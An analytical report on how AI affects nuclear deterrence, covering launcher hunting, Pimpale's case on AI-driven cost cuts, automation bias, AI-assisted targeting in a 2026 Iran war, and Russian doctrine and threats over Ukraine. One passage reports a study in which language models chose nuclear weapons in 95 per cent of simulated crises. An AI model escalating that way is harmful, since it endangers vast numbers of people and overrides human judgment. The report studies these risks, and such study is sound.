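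This is why faster image analysis matters. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than human analysts can examine. Image-recognition software could pick out likely launchers almost at once. If Gerasimov's figure meant that forces could strike a launcher 2.5 times as quickly after sighting it, the search area would shrink to about a sixth of its previous size.

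But analysis is only part of the delay, because the launcher also keeps moving while the weapon flies. If analysis takes an hour and a cruise missile then flies for two hours, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of 45,000 square kilometres. Instant analysis would cut that to 20,000 square kilometres, still about the size of Slovenia. With a ballistic missile that arrives in 30 minutes, the same improvement would cut the area from 11,300 square kilometres to 1,260. Faster analysis therefore helps fast weapons most, and the fast long-range missiles now in service mostly carry nuclear warheads. An attacker with nuclear weapons can also bombard the whole search area, whereas a conventional missile has to land close to the launcher.

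Real launchers cannot drive everywhere, so roads and terrain would shrink these areas. An attacker could also keep watching the launcher and redirect the missile in flight. That requires either a communication link, which the defender can jam, or a weapon that can search for the target on its own, much as Vokin and Makarov propose.

The record of hunting mobile missiles is poor. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) recounts that coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers over 43 days in the 1991 Gulf War. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but the official American survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Most of the objects they hit were probably decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers on infrared sensors and radar.

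Modern image recognition should do better, but the owner of the launchers can also make them harder to find. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) modelled a search that combines several kinds of sensor, including radar satellites. He found that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep the missiles survivable today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. He argues that other studies underestimate the difficulty of the search because they assume that crews will operate the launchers badly. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy, mentions netting over roads, decoys, and moving at night or under cloud, none of which requires the defender to have good AI.

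Loss concludes that AI would bring only marginal gains, because a disarming strike requires a certainty that image recognition cannot provide. He adds that a leader who already believed a nuclear attack was coming might settle for less certainty, since destroying some of the enemy's missiles could look better than waiting to be hit by all of them. So even gains too small to prompt a strike in peacetime could matter in a crisis.

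### Could a large AI lead undermine deterrence?

The boldest recent case that AI could make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy rests on cheaper military hardware as well as better image recognition. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford large fleets of radar satellites to track launchers and submarines, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop any missiles that survived.

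His main example is missile defence. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defender gains the advantage.

Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. At the two American launch companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI eliminated both costs, total spending would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from production. Pimpale expects some savings there, because a satellite component that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But production also includes welding, assembly and materials, and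 he does not assume progress in robotics.

In a longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale finds that the most feasible attack would be a complete surprise in peacetime. Mobile launchers would be in their garrisons, most submarines in port and bombers at known airfields, like those Ukraine attacked with drones in June 2025. The attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, before leaders had time to order retaliation.

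This is a nuclear first strike, supported by non-nuclear sensors and interceptors. It differs greatly from the wars that Russian officers and Arbatov describe, in which days of conventional fighting would give Russia time to disperse its forces. Galileo argues that conventional weapons are eroding deterrence, but he bases this on precision missiles, surveillance and missile defence, not on AI. Neither he nor Pimpale shows that AI would let conventional missiles alone disarm a major nuclear power.

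Winter-Levy and Lalwani were more reassuring in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They expect nuclear deterrence to survive because an attacker would have to succeed against submarines, launchers, silos and command systems at once. The attacker could not rehearse on the real targets, and a president would have to trust an AI system to have found every weapon. One mistake could be catastrophic. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. That matches the lower American estimate during the Cold War of how many warheads would cause unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union.

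Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Pimpale points to research showing that radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and suggests that lasers could find one as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Winter-Levy argues against such ideas, saying that seawater blocks most radar and other electromagnetic signals, that underwater drones cannot operate for long, and that a defender can play recorded submarine noise to mislead sensors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, adds that a large enough sensor network would need better batteries and smaller electronics, which better algorithms do not provide.

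Submarines have not always been safe, however. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal in a first strike.

The two sides disagree most about how fast a defender could respond. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could build the necessary systems in two to five years, and would then counter each new defence faster than its rival could devise another. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think many of the defences are cheap and simple enough for defenders to keep up. They admit that very rapid AI progress could change this, and that cyberattacks on command systems are especially hard to assess.

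For the next few years, the sceptics have the stronger case. Pimpale himself accepts that a defender could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, and his scheme needs about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which a rival would almost certainly notice. The United States has 44 interceptors to protect its homeland from long-range missiles, and he estimates that each is 55 per cent accurate.

Even so, Pimpale expects rivals to react before the leading country has a working system, by expanding their arsenals and relying more on launching as soon as they detect an attack. Russia, with its large and varied arsenal, has less reason to worry than North Korea or Pakistan, but its leaders already believed a conventional disarming strike was possible when the numbers made success very unlikely.

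### Deciding faster

AI used only in conventional war can also affect nuclear risk. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, examines software that helps commanders make decisions in conventional war by organising information, predicting events or recommending actions. Chernavskikh and Palayer think such software can be good at physical predictions, such as where a missile will land, but poor at inferring what an enemy intends. In Acton's scenarios, the dangerous mistakes are about intentions. A system might correctly identify an attack on a radar but give leaders no reliable explanation for it.

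Users may also trust the software too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an experiment in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its advice even when their training and other fully reliable indicators contradicted it. The article also attributes friendly-fire incidents involving American Patriot missiles in 2003 partly to false confidence in automated identification. Neither case involved modern AI, and better-trained users may make fewer such errors, but both show that human operators do not always catch a machine's mistakes.

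Chernavskikh and Palayer also warn that faster warfare could leave leaders less time to correct a mistake. They consider this most dangerous where a country keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes, as Russia and the United States do. States that store warheads separately from their launchers have a built-in delay. Requiring several people to approve a launch and checking an AI system's output against independent sources would also help.

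Speed can also reduce the danger. If software recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders gain time to question the warning, though the benefit depends on how armed forces use that time. A government that trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike can wait, but one that doubts it may prefer a faster response or give lower commanders authority to launch. By raising such doubts, an opponent's progress in finding and hitting targets could also lead to riskier decisions.

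Few governments seem likely to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) discusses a King's College London study in which language models chose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The commentary argues that this result is a poor guide to policy because political leaders have little reason to give up their most important decision. It also argues that AI that speeds up conventional war around them is a greater danger.

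The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel shows how fast AI-assisted targeting can be. American and Israeli forces used AI to analyse potential targets and assign strikes. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about 360 a day, according to AI Frontiers. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

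The speed did not prevent serious errors. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If outdated intelligence was the cause, processing it faster would not have prevented the error.

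The war also included a search for hidden missiles, which Iranian crews tried to fire before American drones circling overhead could find and destroy them. This resembles the hunt for a mobile nuclear launcher, but the number of targets struck does not show what share of the hidden launchers American forces found, or how quickly. American forces could keep drones over Iran and return to targets they had missed, and each launcher that escaped could do only conventional damage because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Russia's air defences would make such patrols far harder, and an attacker trying to disarm Russia would have to find nearly every launcher before any could fire.

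## What the war in Ukraine shows about the nuclear threshold

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but since 2024 it has used drones to attack Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Acton and Arbatov thought that losing these kinds of targets could push Moscow towards nuclear use. Over the same period, Russia widened the list of conventional attacks it might answer with nuclear weapons, and fired a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads. Russia had not used a nuclear weapon by early December 2026.

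### Drones against warning radars

On 23 May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit the early-warning station at Armavir in southern Russia, where two Voronezh-DM radars scan for ballistic missiles. Satellite photographs showed scorching and debris at one of the radar buildings. Three days later, a drone flew about 1,500 km to attack a Voronezh-M radar near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Any damage at Orsk was much harder to see. Russia did not disclose whether either station had stopped working.

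A Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that Russia used the radars to track Ukrainian drones and missiles. But an American official told the newspaper that the radars had played no part in the war, and that Moscow might think its ability to deter the United States was under attack.

Based on the geometry, the Ukrainian explanation seems plausible for Armavir but not for Orsk. A radar of this kind cannot detect targets below the horizon. The distance in kilometres at which a target comes into view is roughly 4.1 times the square root of its height in metres, plus a little for the height of the antenna. A drone flying at 100 metres would therefore stay hidden until it was about 60 km away. An American ATACMS missile, which can climb to about 50 km, could come into view at 900 km if it crossed the sector the radar faces. Armavir is within that distance of Crimea. Orsk is so far from the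 front that a missile would have to climb above 130 km to come into view.

A Russian general could have read the Orsk attack as aimed only at Russia's nuclear warning system. Even so, there was no public sign that Russia had raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. Russia still had its other radars, and a few slow drones did not look like the start of a disarming strike.

### The doctrine of November 2024

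Putin announced changes to Russia's nuclear policy in September 2024 and signed the new text on 19 November. The comparison below shows how the official documents treat conventional attack.

| Situation in which Russia might use nuclear weapons | 2020 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional aggression | Against Russia, if the existence of the state is in danger | Against Russia or Belarus, if it creates a critical threat to their sovereignty or territorial integrity |
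| Launches towards Russia | Reliable information that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies | The same, plus reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off en masse and crossed the Russian border |
| Interference with nuclear retaliation | Attacks on critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Almost unchanged |

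The clause on nuclear retaliation was already in force when Ukraine attacked the radars. The other two changes lower the stated threshold. A state can face a critical threat to its territory without its existence being at risk, and the clause on mass launches gives no number and covers non-nuclear drones and missiles. The 2024 text also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, which is how Moscow sees the actions of Ukraine and its Western suppliers.

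Two months earlier, *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (Fink, Rosa-Hernandez and Overfield, 2024) reported that some Russian experts outside government were advocating a nuclear strike on Europe.

Events soon met the new conditions, if those are read literally. Ukrainian troops had held part of Russia's Kursk region since August 2024 and were still there when Putin signed the new text. In March 2025 Russia's defence ministry said it had shot down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night, so many that it is hard not to call the attack a mass launch. But the president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the text's vague terms let Moscow threaten more often without committing itself to act.

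### Oreshnik

In mid-November 2024 Washington changed its policy and let Ukraine fire ATACMS missiles into Russia. Ukraine used them against an ammunition depot in the Bryansk region on the day Putin signed the new doctrine. Two days later Russia retaliated with a conventional strike, using a missile that few people outside Russia had heard of.

The Oreshnik hit Pivdenmash, Ukraine's main missile plant, in Dnipro. In *The Oreshnik IRBM*, Lewis and Stein (2024) thought this was the first use of an intermediate-range ballistic missile in combat. They traced the missile to the RS-26, which Russia made by removing the third stage from the Yars, an intercontinental nuclear missile. The Soviet Union had used the same method to build the SS-20, the missile at the centre of the European nuclear crisis of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

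*Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) reports that the Oreshnik fired at Dnipro carried 36 flechettes, or metal darts, without explosives. The missile can instead carry up to six nuclear warheads. The darts could do harm only by impact, and satellite photographs of the factory showed little damage, but Putin claimed a week later that several Oreshniks fired together would have an effect comparable to that of a nuclear weapon. Marshal Ogarkov had predicted something similar for precision weapons forty years earlier, though one strike with inert darts is poor evidence that his prediction has come true.

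Russia warned the United States before the launch. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said an automatic notice had gone out 30 minutes earlier through the centre that the two countries use to reduce nuclear risk, although Russia was not obliged to send one for a missile of this range. The Pentagon confirmed receiving a brief warning. Russia evidently wanted to frighten Western governments without Washington mistaking the missile for a nuclear attack.

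The episode fits the Russian officers' case fairly well. Moscow had a response more dramatic than another cruise missile raid but well short of nuclear use. The safety of that response depended heavily on Moscow's advance notice to Washington, because American satellites can detect a launch but cannot determine whether the missile carries darts or nuclear warheads. In a war with NATO, Russia might withhold the notice to preserve surprise, and Washington might not believe it anyway.

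In January 2026 Russia fired another Oreshnik, at the Lviv region near the Polish border. It called the strike retaliation for a drone attack on one of Putin's residences, which Ukraine denied carrying out. Ukrainian officials thought this missile, too, carried inert warheads.

By then Russia had also begun deploying the system in Belarus. President Alexander Lukashenko announced its arrival in December 2025. Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify the likely site as a disused airfield at Krichev, five kilometres from the Russian border. The missile probably has a range of about 3,500 km when carrying several warheads, enough to reach London from there.

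The main clue that Russia built the Oreshnik base to handle nuclear warheads was a rebuilt railhead. Secure railheads like this one serve units of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, but army units with Iskander missiles generally do not have them. The Iskander's nuclear warheads are stored separately, and specialist troops take them by convoy to the launchers in the field. Observers who saw those convoys moving would have some warning that Russia was considering nuclear use. They may get less warning from a base built to handle nuclear warheads, and NATO planners would probably have to treat any Oreshnik leaving it as potentially nuclear.

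### Operation Spider's Web

Ukraine's most ambitious attack on Russian nuclear forces came on 1 June 2025. Its security service, the SBU, had smuggled small drones into Russia, hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries and parked the lorries near air bases. The SBU says it used 117 drones. The attack hit bombers at several bases, including Olenya in the Arctic and Belaya in Siberia, which is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

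Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including a third of the cruise missile carriers at Russia's main bomber bases. American officials told Reuters they estimated that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged only that several aircraft had caught fire. Even by the American estimate, the loss is serious, because Russia no longer builds the two main types involved, the Tu-95 and the Tu-22M3.

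These bombers had been firing conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, so Kyiv had an ordinary military reason to attack them. They can also carry nuclear weapons. Keith Kellogg, then President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of an opponent's nuclear forces raises the risk.

Almost all the evidence about AI comes from the SBU, which says that operators flew the drones remotely and that when some lost their signal, AI software took over and completed the mission along a planned route. The SBU has not disclosed how many drones switched over or how many of those hit an aircraft. AI may therefore have made the attack more resistant to jamming, but nobody outside Ukraine can tell how much it mattered. The hardest problem was getting the drones within a few kilometres of the bombers, which the SBU solved by smuggling them in on lorries. The targets were parked in the open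 at known bases, so the raid is little evidence of whether AI could find a hidden missile launcher.

Trump said Putin told him by telephone that he would have to respond. On 6 June Russia attacked Kyiv and other cities with more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles, and called this a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Raids of that size were already common, so it is hard to identify any extra retaliation for the attack on the bombers.

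### The threats of 2026

Ukrainian attacks and Russian rhetoric both grew bolder in 2026. In mid-November Ukraine brought down a road span of the Kerch bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea. Hill (2026), in the personal blog *Ukraine Update*, describes weeks of attacks on nearby radars and air defences, followed by two nights of drones and missiles against the bridge. The Financial Times reported that Russia then fired missiles at three bridges in Kyiv. On 22 November seven Ukrainian naval drones sank the Russian corvette *Merkury* off Benghazi in Libya, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026* (2026).

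The next day Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published an article on nuclear weapons in the *Moscow Journal of International Law*. According to Kommersant's *Медведев назвал условие использования ядерного оружия Россией* (2026), he wrote that Russia had never decided to use them in Ukraine because it had not needed to. But he thought a pre-emptive strike was possible if Western countries gave Ukraine nuclear arms, and added that the president is "not only entitled but obliged" to use nuclear weapons in the circumstances set out in Russia's doctrine.

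Medvedev argued that a massed non-nuclear attack able to cause industrial, environmental or social catastrophe raises the question of striking first with nuclear weapons, according to *Медведев назвал условие для упреждающего ядерного удара* (Rutkovskaya, 2026), a report for Russian state media. This goes beyond the 2024 doctrine he was interpreting, which creates no obligation to strike first. The doctrine lists such catastrophes among the dangers that nuclear deterrence is supposed to counter, but not among the conditions for nuclear use.

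Medvedev wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike possible, but that Moscow weighs every factor, including whether a response would be proportionate to the damage (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, Newsweek). By his account, events can meet the conditions in Russia's doctrine without leading to nuclear use.

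The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, read the article as an attempt to make Western governments stop Ukraine's strikes on Russia. *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари дронами* (Skuratov, 2026) summarises the assessment of 23 November, in which the institute adds that years of such strikes have not made Russian nuclear use any more likely. This is consistent with what Russia has done, but outsiders can only guess how close its leaders have come to using nuclear weapons.

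A week before the article appeared, Putin signed a declaration with Trump and Xi Jinping. According to Sanders, it reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought. Russia has long endorsed that wording while keeping the right to use nuclear weapons first, so it would not contradict Russian doctrine. Kommersant, however, describes the declaration as ruling out nuclear use in any circumstances, which would.

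*The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) explains why Moscow might care about the wording of its nuclear doctrine. When Putin raised the readiness of his nuclear forces three days into the 2022 invasion, the UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to deplore the move. Russian officials then denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and began pointing to the conditions in their doctrine. The doctrine thus came to limit Russian threats. The looser 2024 text gives officials more room to make them, as Medvedev's article shows.

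Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, is a more dangerous case because NATO surrounds it on land. After an American general said in July 2025 that NATO could capture it quickly, the Russian parliamentarian Leonid Slutsky replied that an attack there would bring retaliation under the nuclear doctrine. In December 2025, Putin warned more vaguely that a blockade would lead to a large-scale armed conflict. The 2024 doctrine lists the isolation of part of Russia, including by blocking vital transport links, among the dangers that nuclear deterrence should counter. The destruction of the Kerch bridge's road span arguably fit that description, since Moscow claims Crimea as Russian, but Russia responded with conventional force.

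### What nuclear non-use shows

The record is strong evidence against the claim that Russia automatically responds with nuclear weapons when a conventional attack hits its nuclear forces or meets a condition in its doctrine. Ukrainian attacks have done both without drawing a nuclear response, as Kroenig and Massa would have predicted.

The absence of nuclear use after the raids on Armavir, Orsk and the bomber bases is weak evidence that such attacks are safe. If each raid had carried an independent one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 73 per cent chance that none of the three led to it. Three raids without nuclear use therefore cannot rule out a one-in-ten risk, which few governments would knowingly accept.

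Because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, a Russian leader also does not have to wonder whether a Ukrainian drone attack on a radar will be followed by a Ukrainian nuclear strike. The leader would have to consider an American nuclear strike if the United States attacked the same radar, as in Acton's scenario.

The war has not tested two of Acton's three mechanisms, misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window. Both concern how the United States would react to an attack on its satellites and command systems, and Russia has not attacked those. The Oreshnik launch was a narrower test of whether the United States would mistake a nuclear-capable missile for a nuclear attack. The United States did not, but it had advance notice and the missile was heading for Ukraine.

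Stulberg (2026), in *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, accepts that Ukraine's small, intermittent raids on bombers are nothing like a surprise first strike, but worries that the damage could accumulate until Moscow thinks a preventive nuclear attack on a non-nuclear enemy is worth the risk. Since the raids have not ended Russia's ability to retaliate, this remains a possibility rather than a trend, but Russia's tolerance of earlier raids does not mean it will tolerate later ones.

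### Whether Russia's missiles have deterred or coerced anyone

The Oreshnik is the clearest test of non-nuclear deterrence, because Putin presented it as a response to Western missiles hitting Russia. Deterrence failed within days. The Russian defence ministry itself reported that Ukraine fired ATACMS at the Kursk region again on 23 and 25 November 2024.

The wider missile campaign has not forced Ukraine to submit either. In August 2024 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia had launched 9,590 missiles and almost 14,000 drones since the invasion. The missile total exceeds the 9,000 precision missiles that Slipchenko thought would destroy 300 critical targets in a country. But the comparison overstates Russia's campaign, since roughly 3,000 of the missiles were air-defence missiles fired at ground targets, and Russia spread its attacks over two and a half years.

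In June 2024 President Zelensky said Ukraine had lost nine gigawatts of electricity capacity to Russian strikes, half of the previous winter's peak demand. Ukraine kept fighting and built up its own long-range strikes on Russian refineries, bases and ships. This supports Kaushal and Dolzikova's view that attacks on civilian infrastructure bring retaliation more than it supports the Russian officers' hopes for "dosed" damage.

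Russia was intensifying its strikes on Kyiv and other cities in early December 2026, with three daytime attacks in a row (Bern, 2026, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*). Peace talks were under way, so the bombardment could still affect the terms. Critical Threats reports that the American negotiator Jared Kushner said on 22 November that Washington would consider security guarantees for Ukraine similar to NATO's, and that Russian officials rejected the idea.

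Russia may have had more success with the West, which has armed Ukraine but not joined the war. Analysts mostly credit nuclear threats for that caution but disagree about how much they achieved. Re: Russia's *The Doctrine of Nuclear Non-Deterrence* (2024) argues that the threats effectively limited the amount and quality of military aid. Blank (2025), in *Vladimir Putin's endless nuclear threats are a sign of Russian weakness*, calls them only partly successful, and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reports that their results have frustrated Russia's leaders. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) says Putin was still using them to "bully and coerce" in the autumn of 2026.

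Russia's conventional missiles may have added to Western caution, since governments have reason to fear both the damage an Oreshnik could do with conventional warheads and the possibility that it carries nuclear ones. But no Western government has publicly said it stayed out of the war because of Russia's conventional missiles alone, and Moscow has continued to make nuclear threats.
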